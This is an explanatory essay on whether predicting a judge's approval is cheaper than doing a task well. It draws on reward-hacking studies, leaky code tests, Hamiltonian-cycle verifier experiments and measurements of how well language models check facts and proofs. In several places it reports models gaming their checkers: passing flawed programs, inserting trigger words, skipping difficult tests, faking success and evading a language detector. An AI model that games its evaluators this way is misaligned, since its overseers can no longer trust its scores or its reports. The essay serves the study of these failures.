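# Whether Predicting an Evaluator's Approval Is Easier Than Doing the Task Well

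## What is being compared, and what would make approval cheaper

Developers train AI models largely by scoring their outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from a person, another model or a suite of automatic tests. These judges seldom have access to everything that determines whether the work is good, so predicting what the judge will approve, and aiming for that, might be easier for a model than doing the task well. If so, training might favor aiming for approval before the model has fully learned the task.

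Suppose a model must write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the judge consists of two tests that the model can see. The function must return true for 2024 and false for 2023. A correct function returns true for years divisible by 4, except century years that aren't divisible by 400. Two simpler functions also pass both tests. One only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, so it gets 1900 wrong. The other returns true for 2024 and false for every other year.

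Someone facing this judge could do three different jobs. Predicting the verdict on a given function means working out its answer for two years. Winning approval means writing any function that gives the answers the judge expects for those two years. Good work means writing one that is right for every year. The jobs get harder in that order here, but the order can differ with other tests and judges. If the test asked for the prime factors of an enormous number, one multiplication would predict the verdict on any proposed answer, but winning approval would require finding the factors, which is as hard as doing the task well. With a moody human judge, predicting the verdict could be the hardest of the three jobs.

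Real test suites have the same weakness as the two leap-year tests. MBPP, a widely used collection of basic Python problems, has about three tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small model and ran them against roughly 105 more tests per problem. About 15% of the programs that passed MBPP's own tests failed the extra ones. But the extra tests have faults too. Zhang audited 2,821 programs from a later training run that had passed MBPP's tests and failed the extra ones, and found real bugs in only 48% of them. The share of passing programs that are actually wrong is therefore perhaps half of that 15%. The same problem occurs in larger software tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a re-test of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, that found 345 patches wrongly labeled as passing.

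### Judges, and what they can see

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model (the "policy") to produce outputs that people score highly. Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a sample and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score an output. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs during training. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares answers with a key or runs tests.

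Partial observability means that the judge sees only part of what determines true quality. Two leap-year tests check only two years, and a user who rates a chatbot's summary of some web pages without opening them sees only the summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal theory of this condition and shows that ordinary RLHF then favors the policy whose work looks best to the judge, which may not be the policy whose work is best.

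The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a model checks solutions and how well it produces them. For example, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France but fail to name the capital when asked. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual gaps like this one from aesthetic gaps (recognizing great prose without being able to write it) and computational gaps, whose classic form is the P versus NP question in complexity theory. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term differently, to mean how often at least one of several sampled answers is correct, minus how often the checker picks a correct one. A large gap in that sense indicates poor checking, so the two kinds of figure should not be plotted together.

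Even a large gap in Davidson and colleagues' sense does not determine how hard a verdict is to predict, because their gap concerns checking an answer against the truth, while predicting a verdict means working out what one particular judge will decide. If the judge is a pair of visible tests, predicting its verdict is easier than checking whether the answer is correct, but the verdict of a judge with undisclosed prejudices may be harder to predict than the truth.

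### When approval takes fewer tries than correctness

If the judge approves all good work, approval is never harder to obtain than quality. A model that keeps trying will produce an approved output at least as soon as a good one, and any more deliberate method that reliably produces good work also reliably gets approval. Approval is easier only if the judge also approves some bad outputs (false positives) and the model can find them.

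On a programming task harder than the leap-year one, a model might write a correct program in 2% of its tries and a flawed program that passes the tests in another 10%. It would then need about 8 tries on average to win approval and 50 to write a correct program, and five in six of the approved programs would be flawed. If the judge made no errors, winning approval would also take 50 tries.

Real judges also reject good work, and if they reject enough of it, getting approval takes more tries than getting a correct program. For example, if the judge rejects half of the correct programs and approves no flawed ones, approval takes 100 tries while correctness still takes 50.

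| Judge | Good programs approved, per 100 tries | Flawed programs approved, per 100 tries | Average tries for approval | Average tries for a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all good work and some bad | 2 | 10 | 8 | 50 |
| Makes no errors | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Rejects half of good work, approves no bad | 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Rejects half of good work, approves a little bad | 1 | 0.5 | 67 | 50 |

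In general, getting approval is easier than doing the task well when the model's attempts include more bad outputs that the evaluator approves than good outputs that it rejects. It is harder when they include fewer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that retrying until a program passes the tests cannot lower the chance that the passing program is wrong. They also found, on MBPP and a similar benchmark, that passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often, mainly on problems with poor tests. This suggests that the gap in difficulty between winning approval and doing the task well is largest while a model is still weak.

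Whether the model can find a checker's false positives matters as much as whether they exist. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model started writing code and making up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic judges, reports final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with an error-free checker. Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the phrase and on whether answers containing it tended to be right.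 The model stopped producing rare phrases that went with wrong answers, so the checker's error had no effect.

The same team built an extreme case of the reversed order, a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. To be approved, a model had to do the arithmetic correctly and also find a way around the rule against English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

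Gupta and Joshi found that the direction of a judge's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The type of judge is only a rough guide. Checkers that match answers by rule err mostly by rejecting good work, and model judges err mostly by accepting bad work. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and approved no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that is right 2% of the time would need an average of about 56 tries to get approval from the rule-based checker and about 3 from the model judge. This calculation assumes that the rates carry over to a different model's outputs, and Gupta and Joshi warn that a judge's errors can shift even as a single model improves. Both patterns have exceptions. One reward model in the survey rejected 39% of correct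 answers and approved 2% of wrong ones, and rule-based checkers that test only a stand-in for the right answer accept bad work. Test suites for code can also err in either direction. MBPP's tests accept bad work, but *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of a newly built suite for coding agents in which 24 of 28 defects caused good work to be rejected and 2 caused bad work to be accepted.

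### Four meanings of "cheaper"

Counting the number of tries measures computation per answer. Davidson and colleagues note that checking has a structural advantage by this measure, because it usually ends in a yes or a no, while producing an answer means choosing a sequence of words, with a chance of going wrong at each. The flawed leap-year function also takes less computation, since it does one division where the correct function may need three.

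"Cheaper" can also mean having a shorter description. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what might motivate trained models, treats the pursuit of reward as one simple goal that applies in every context. Training may reinforce such a goal in more situations than it would a rote habit like hardcoding the answers to faulty tests. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because acting on "produce what the judge will approve" takes knowledge of each judge, and "do what the user meant" is about as short.

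One skill may be easier than another because it takes fewer training examples to learn. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models, and the models consistently learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it. This fits with learning theory, in which separating right answers from wrong ones is generally easier than learning the whole distribution of answers. But these findings concern recognizing the truth. Predicting a judge's approval also requires learning the judge's quirks, which may take a great many examples if the judge departs from the truth in arbitrary ways.

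Lastly, the model may have learned the skill already. Language models are first trained to predict an enormous body of text, and they don't have to learn again whatever they pick up there when the scoring begins. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that any capable model has strong reason to represent the user, the developer and the grader that assigns its reward. Pretraining also supplies mistakes that the tests fail to catch. Zhang looked at 11 persistent sources of wrongly approved programs. On 9 of them, the characteristic error was at least as common in the model's passing-but-wrong programs before any training against the tests as it was afterwards.

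These advantages can conflict. The division-by-4 function is shorter and faster than the correct one, but the full calendar rule appears many times in any large language model's training text, so the model will probably write the correct function at the first attempt. Pretraining has made the correct leap-year function easier to produce, even if the tests would accept either one.

### Cheap approval without approval-seeking

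Predicting approval could be easier than doing the task well in all four senses, and the model still might not seek approval. Approval-seeking means choosing outputs by what the model expects the judge to approve. Højmark and colleagues, who call it reward-seeking, use the term only to the extent that a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. Training does not require the model to do either. In a common method, the model writes a batch of answers to one prompt and the judge scores each one. The judge affects the update only through these scores, and the update raises the probability of the answers that beat the batch's average.

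*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this procedure as natural selection among recurring kinds of answer. If the judge's errors are random, they slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the judge approves good answers more often than bad ones. In the 2% and 10% example, the judge approves all the good programs and about a tenth of the bad, so random errors of that size would do little lasting harm. But tests do not err at random. The same flawed program passes every time and earns the same reward as a correct one. The paper also shows that when several kinds of correct answer earn equal reward, the kind with the largest initial share takes over. The same mathematics should apply to flawed programs that always pass, since the update treats them the same as correct ones. If the 10% all share one kind of mistake, that mistake would take over, even if the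 model has no information about the tests. However, this kind of training cannot reinforce answers the model never writes.

In actual training, the effect has been milder than that, at least on a small scale. Zhang trained one copy of a model on MBPP's own tests and another on the extra tests, for 400 steps each. In about 12% of the batches where at least one program passed MBPP's tests, none of those programs also passed the extra tests, so training rewarded only false positives. Even so, false positives did not become a larger share of the approved programs. The copy trained on MBPP's own tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the two copies finished within a quarter of a point of each other on held-out problems. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the result is weak evidence about longer runs or more capable models.

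A model can therefore win approval with little effort, out of habit. The extreme case, described in the blog post *Physics of RL*, is a look-up table that stores a high-scoring action for every training situation and has no concept of reward. A more realistic example, from the post that accompanied the paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and it requires no reasoning about who is scoring. Conversely, a model that reasons about what will pass will conclude that it has to do the work if the judge makes no errors. Its outputs will then match those of a model whose only goal is to do the task well.

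Researchers disagree about which of these current training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* contrasts the view that powerful models will learn to pursue reward with the view that reward only instills context-dependent habits. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that habit better describes today's models. Their tendency to fake success looks like a reflex because it persists even when the user plainly dislikes it, whereas a model pursuing approval would adapt. This is good evidence that the models aren't seeking the user's approval, but weaker evidence that they aren't seeking a training judge's, since a user's annoyance reveals very little about the judge.

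### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for expecting approval-seeking runs as follows.

1. The judge approves some bad work.
2. The model can find such work at lower cost than it can do good work, and the judge does not reject so much good work as to cancel the saving.
3. The model can predict the judge's verdict on a given output more cheaply than it can do the task.
4. The model can turn those predictions into approved outputs, whether by discarding candidates that would fail or by building toward what the judge checks, and the whole process still costs less than good work.
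5. Training reinforces this way of choosing outputs faster than it reinforces skill at the task, and faster than it reinforces habits that win the same approval without any thought of the judge.
6. Therefore training favors approval-seeking before the model is fully competent.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. If the judge never approves bad work, a model that predicts the judge perfectly still has to do the work. The fourth premise fails when prediction is easy but doesn't help the model find an answer, as with the prime factors. The model can then only predict accurately that its answer will be rejected. The fifth premise matters most and has the least support so far. The leap-year function, the decimal sums and Zhang's programs all show bad work being approved, but habit explains each case.

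## Hamiltonian cycles: learning to check without learning to solve

Suppose seven roads join six towns: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, C–E, D–F and E–F. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the roads that visits every town exactly once before returning to the start. Checking a proposed tour takes one pass through it, to confirm that each town appears once and that a road leads from each town to the next. The tour A, B, D, C, E, F fails only at the last step, because no road leads from F back to A. The tour A, B, D, F, E, C passes, and it is the only one of the 60 possible round trips through six towns that does.

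Six towns have only 60 possible round trips, which are easy to try, but ten towns have 181,440 and twenty have about 61 quadrillion. Checking one tour of twenty towns still takes only twenty look-ups. There are much better methods than trying every order, but no known method is fast on every map. Some maps are easy. On the six-town map, for example, A, B, E and F have only two roads each, so a tour has to use all of those roads, which determines the whole route.

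Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a fast method can check. Whether a map has a tour is a question in NP, because the tour itself is the proof. Nobody knows how to give a short proof for every map that has no tour. Every question in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are the same. The tour question is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every other question in NP.

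P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), and most computer scientists believe that the classes differ. AI has recently produced results on two related questions. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long treated as a warm-up for it (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A month earlier, OpenAI reported that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain problems in NP must grow exponentially with their size. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) calls the hypothesis a foundational assumption of the field. The first result fits the view that finding a solution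 is harder than checking one, while the second is a reason not to assume that the difference is always as large as researchers had thought.

### A model that can rank tours but not write them

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used Hamiltonian cycles to test an idea about reward models. The usual kind, an explicit reward model, is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score for an answer depends on how much more likely the model has become to write that answer since training began:

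r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes y, π_ref(y|x) is that probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. The same model therefore both scores and writes answers, and raising an answer's score makes the model more likely to write it.

Implicit reward models tend to rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit reward models do. One proposed explanation was that implicit models have to learn to produce answers as well as check them. If finding a Hamiltonian cycle is harder than checking one, a model that must learn to do both might fall behind a model that only has to check.

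Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model doesn't have to learn both. Their Theorem 1 shows that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one while becoming only a fixed number of times more likely to write a correct answer. To state this formally, let C(x) be the set of correct answers to prompt x. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ > 0 if r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ for every prompt x, every correct answer y⁺ and every incorrect answer y⁻. An implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if, for every prompt,

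π(C(x)|x) ≤ π_ref(C(x)|x) · exp(δ/β).

The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the untrained model's probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β). It then divides all the probabilities for a given prompt by the same number so that they add up to 1 again. Every correct answer then scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one. The divisor is at least 1, so the probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

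For example, suppose this factor is 10 and the original model writes a correct tour once in a billion tries. The new model ranks tours perfectly but writes a correct one only about once in 100 million tries. The factor is the same for every prompt, so if the original model's success rate collapses as maps get bigger, the new model's does too. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length. They prove that a model can become a verifier without becoming an efficient generator.

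The construction shows that such a model is possible, but it takes the set of correct answers as given, so it doesn't establish that training will find one or how much computation the checking requires. The factor can also be large. With β = 0.01, as in the main experiment, a margin of 0.1 allows the chance of a correct answer to grow about 22,000-fold. A smaller margin allows less growth, and any positive margin ranks the answers perfectly.

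To see what training does in practice, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They made each map of ten towns by laying down the roads for one random tour, so that every map had at least one tour, and then adding each other possible road with probability 0.2. The maps averaged 17 roads. Each example paired a map with a real tour and an ordering of the towns that was not a tour. They used 1,000 examples for training and 200 for testing. Training pushed the score of the real tour above that of the false one.

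| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, training maps | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, test maps | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct tours written | Cannot write tours | 0 |

The figures are averages over three runs. The researchers tested writing by sampling one answer from the implicit model for each map in the training and test sets, and none was a correct tour. They got similar results with 8 and 12 towns, with fewer or more roads, and with other training settings.

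The checking task may have been easier than it appears from these numbers, because the model only had to choose between two orderings. If the false tours were random orderings, about six of their ten steps would follow no road, and a rough count of missing roads would nearly always identify the real tour. A verifier in the theorem's sense must also give a lower score to an ordering with a single missing road. The writing task was hard for this model, but an ordinary program can find a tour of ten towns in a fraction of a second. The model's zero successes in 1,200 samples are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 400.

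The experiment therefore provides little evidence about P versus NP. It does show that a network can learn from a judge's verdicts to predict which of two outputs the judge will prefer, and still be unable to produce one the judge would approve. In this case, predicting the verdict took less training than doing the task.

### Is checking usually easier?

Many other tasks, like the tour problem, are easier to check than to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists sudoku, crosswords, and the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though you can quickly see whether the site works.

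In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people draw this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. This is trivial, since the program can just print a word and end, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

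Several commenters on Wentworth's post reply that this compares making one program with checking all programs. A judge only has to check the programs that someone submits, and the easiest halting programs to write are also easy to check. For example, a program with no loops or recursive calls always stops. One commenter compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If a pile is barely over six inches, it is difficult to measure, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a judge who receives a program that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for a simpler one.

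The judge can also make checking easier by asking for evidence. One commenter offers a different counterexample, the task of producing a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognizing the result as such a product generally requires factoring it. This is a better example than halting programs because the particular output is hard to check even though it was easy to make. If the judge also asks for the two primes, however, the number is easy to check. Another commenter points out that "verify", in the theory of NP, means checking a proof of the answer, and someone who submits a program could likewise supply a proof that it halts.

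Wentworth answers that the producer may be working against the judge. A producer who searches for outputs that fool the judge will find some that look clear but are wrong, and the judge will see no reason to send them back. Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that secure software is easier to write than to verify.

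The commenter with the sand pile replies that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. As evidence, the commenter cites a competition where programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking C code, and laypeople quickly recognize the tricks when shown them. Wentworth is unconvinced because people would seldom notice the cases where even the explanation was too hard to follow. A third participant adds that an assistant who only points out flaws can't show that none are left.

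Wentworth's concern applies especially to training, which reinforces flaws that get past the judge even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A flaw may be easy to confirm, but someone has to find it first. The commenters' reply works best where the judge can demand outputs that are simple to check in full, as a tour of ten towns always is.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a separate exchange with Wentworth that the gap between evaluating work and doing it varies by field. Christiano thinks that in mathematics, recognizing good work is much easier than producing it, and that the gap is also large in physics and computer science. In some other fields, he thinks, everything depends on complicated judgments, and evaluation isn't much easier than doing the work. He places AI alignment research somewhere in between. Wentworth agrees that the gap varies, but thinks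 this is because mathematics and physics have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment research still lacks. Measurements of how well language models check and answer questions about facts and mathematics can test part of this disagreement.

Christiano also does not think the size of this gap is closely related to the worry that a model will find it easier to hijack its reward than to do a challenging task. The tour problem supports that view. Its gap between checking and finding is as wide as any in NP, but a judge that checks every road will still reject any false tour a model submits.

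### What it costs to predict a verdict

The halting problem has no general solution, but a particular judge's verdict on a program can be easy to predict. Suppose the judge runs each program for ten minutes and approves it if it has stopped by then. Anyone can predict the verdict by doing the same, without knowing whether a program that is still running would eventually stop.

The same reasoning applies to any judge. A model given the judge's procedure and all the information the judge has can carry out the procedure itself, so predicting the verdict takes no more computation than judging. It may take much less. For example, a model given a short program with no loops can predict, without running the program, that it will pass the ten-minute test.

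Predicting a judge's verdict can take as much work as doing the task when the judge has information the model lacks. A judge who grades mathematics with an answer key only has to compare two numbers, but a model without the key may have to solve the problem to know whether its answer will pass. Hidden test cases cause a similar difficulty. If the judge's procedure involves chance, the model can at best predict the probability of approval.

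With human judges, the model usually doesn't know the procedure and has to infer it from past verdicts, so it may learn only a poor approximation. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds were always right on the original wordings. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned which words won approval and not the underlying rule.

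Even perfect prediction may not help a model win approval, as with the prime factors of an enormous number. Predicting the verdict on a proposed tour of ten towns takes at most ten look-ups, but a judge that checks every road approves only real tours, so the model still has to find one. It could propose orderings and discard those that would fail. On a map with a single tour, this would take an average of about 90,000 proposals for ten towns and about 30 quadrillion for twenty, even if the model never repeated one. It could search more efficiently by following only existing roads and backing out of dead ends, but it would then be relying on skill at finding tours.

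An imperfect predictor helps even less. Suppose a model has learned from examples to recognize tours, but accepts one false tour in a hundred. On a ten-town map with a single tour, it would accept about 1,800 false ones. It could still do very well at choosing between two orderings, as Pythia-1B did, but it would be nearly useless for finding a tour.

A judge's errors don't necessarily make its approval easier to win. If the judge didn't check for a road back to the start, it would approve A, B, D, C, E, F on the six-town map, even though no road leads from F back to A. But finding an ordering that passes this weaker check is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is also among the hardest problems in NP. However, if the judge checked only that every town appeared once, the model could win approval by listing the towns alphabetically.

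## Facts, mathematics and proofs: how far checking outruns answering in language models

Anyone can check a tour by looking up its roads, but few of the questions people ask language models have such a mechanical check. Checking an answer about history or calculus takes much the same knowledge and reasoning as producing one. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' ability to answer, to check answers and to explain what is wrong with them. Their measurements suggested that even large models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques. Researchers have since measured the gap between checking and answering on facts, mathematics and written proofs. Its size depends heavily on which wrong answers the models have to reject.

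### Facts

Davidson and colleagues gave each model two scores. The answering score was the share of questions it answered correctly. For the checking score, they showed the model a true answer and a false one, and averaged how often it accepted the first and rejected the second. They tested commercial models on closing values of the S&P 500, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made each false answer by slightly altering the true one, such as by changing a basketball score by up to 10 points.

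| Model | Answers correctly | Accepts true answers | Rejects false answers | Checking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |

Every model scores higher at checking than at answering, by 18 to 39 percentage points. The raw difference can mislead, because random guessing would score 50% at checking and almost nothing at answering. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap in the table, but it checks less accurately than random guessing and often declines to answer.

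Even when a model is better at checking answers than producing them, checking may not help it answer. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gives the right score half the time, accepts the right score 80% of the time and rejects a wrong one 88% of the time. If it searched for the right score by checking candidates, it would accept about 48 of every 400 wrong scores close to the truth. The imperfect tour-checker had the same problem.

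The gap also depends on how often a fact appears in training text. If a fact appears too rarely, a model can neither recall nor recognize it. If it appears more often, the model can recognize it but not recall it, and if it appears often enough, the model can do both. The commercial models went through these stages in order. They reached the last stage earliest for the share index, which gets the most coverage, and never fully reached it for the lottery.

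Later training can reopen the gap between checking and answering. When Davidson and colleagues trained their eight open models on unrelated facts, the models' recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. After the researchers replaced an invented fact's answer with a new one, the models gave only the new answer when asked but accepted both when checking. A judge with this weakness would approve outdated answers. The commercial models showed a similar weakness on the weekly Billboard song chart, where they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten.

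Extra reasoning did little to close the gap. Raising the effort setting from low to medium left the models' answering scores almost unchanged. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true answers, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

One study, Song and colleagues' *Mind the Gap* (2024), found no gap between checking and answering when it tested the open model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues think the model had seen those facts often enough to both recall and recognize them. The method may also have contributed. The study measured whether a model could improve its results by filtering its own answers, and a model is probably worse at rejecting its own mistakes than at rejecting a number that someone else has altered.

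*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) described cases where the gap was reversed, with models seeming better at producing outputs than at understanding them. Those cases involved different kinds of task, and researchers don't yet know what determines the direction of the gap.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot

In most training, the judge sees mistakes that a model actually made. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o, all well behind today's best, solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged the others' solutions without an answer key.

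The judges accepted correct solutions more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so their own mistakes led them to reject correct solutions. Such mistakes were involved in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems. Checking therefore partly depended on solving, which leaves less room for a gap between the two on the hardest problems.

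The strength of the model that wrote the solution had a larger effect on which errors got through. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared them on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone do not explain the difference. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong models more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

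To see what this does to a judge's usefulness, let β be the share of correct answers that the judge approves and α the share of wrong ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses these two rates to analyze answers that survive a check. By Bayes's rule,

odds that an approved answer is correct = (odds before the check) × β/α.

Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers from either model and approves wrong answers at the rates above, so α is 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. If the weak model is right 40% of the time, the check raises the share of correct answers from 40% to about 65%. If the strong model is right 80% of the time, the check raises it only to about 81%. The weak model still has more errors among its approved answers, as Stroebl and colleagues found with programs, because it makes more errors to begin with, even though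 each one is much less likely to be approved.

The effect is greatest when a fluent model is given problems it can't yet solve. If each model solved 2% of a set of hard problems, a correct answer would take 50 tries on average. At the rates above, the weak model would win approval after about 3 tries and the strong model after little more than 1. This assumes the rates hold for harder problems, which is plausible for wrong solutions, since difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the judges caught them. The strong model gains its advantage by writing coherently and needs no knowledge of the judge.

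Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but the pattern varied with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy leveled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On easy problems, judges improved sharply once they could solve about 90% of the problems themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to filter other models' answers. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the filter cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, mostly because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o added at most about 10 percentage points and was not much more useful than a small open judge.

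### Written proofs

A judge that only compares final answers can approve a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning. A proof has to be judged on the reasoning itself. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing proofs for 245 university-level problems and on judging 888 model-written proofs. Mathematicians with doctoral training had marked those 888 proofs and located the errors. The last column below counts a rejection only if the judge also gave a sound reason for it.

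| Model | Valid proofs, undergraduate problems | Valid proofs, doctoral exam problems | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects them for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
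| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

A model's skill at writing proofs is a poor predictor of its skill at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many undergraduate results as gpt-oss-120b, yet each accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs. The last column complicates the suggestion by Saunders and colleagues that their models had knowledge missing from their critiques. GPT-5.5 often rejected an invalid proof for reasons that did not match the real error, so some of its correct verdicts may have been luck.

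These rates probably exaggerate how often the models would err on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept plausible ones on which an automatic judge had given inconsistent verdicts. But proofs like these matter most to the question of whether winning approval is easier than doing good work, since they are the ones that training on a judge's verdicts could reinforce by mistake.

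*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested whether models could check proofs, using 247 correct proofs and 53 faulty ones. Most of the errors were rejections of correct proofs, and one model, DeepSeek-V3, rejected all 247. This appears to be the opposite of the earlier pattern, but the models had far fewer opportunities to approve a faulty proof. Some still approved faulty proofs at a high rate, including DeepSeek-Reasoner, which approved 28 of the 53.

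Instructions can also change which way a judge errs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could catch the vast majority of errors when given several prompts designed to find them, but the same prompts led the models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A developer can therefore make approval harder to win, but the judge will then reject some good work.

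Another way to make a judge stricter is to run it repeatedly. Kong and colleagues graded the models' own proofs with a specially trained judge that approves a proof only if eight separate readings all find it correct. Repetition helps less when the readings miss the same errors. Suppose a judge approves 30% of wrong proofs on one reading. If the readings were independent, only about 1 wrong proof in 15,000 would pass all eight. But if the 30% are proofs with a kind of flaw the judge never detects, all of them would pass. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* describes the worst case as errors that the writer tends to make and the judge fails to catch. Training can reinforce such errors, just as it can reinforce flawed programs that always pass their tests.

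### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that each step follows from the definitions and what came before. The code contains everything that determines whether the proof is valid, so the checker has all the information it needs.

A model can predict the checker's verdict by running it, but this may require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the result was 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

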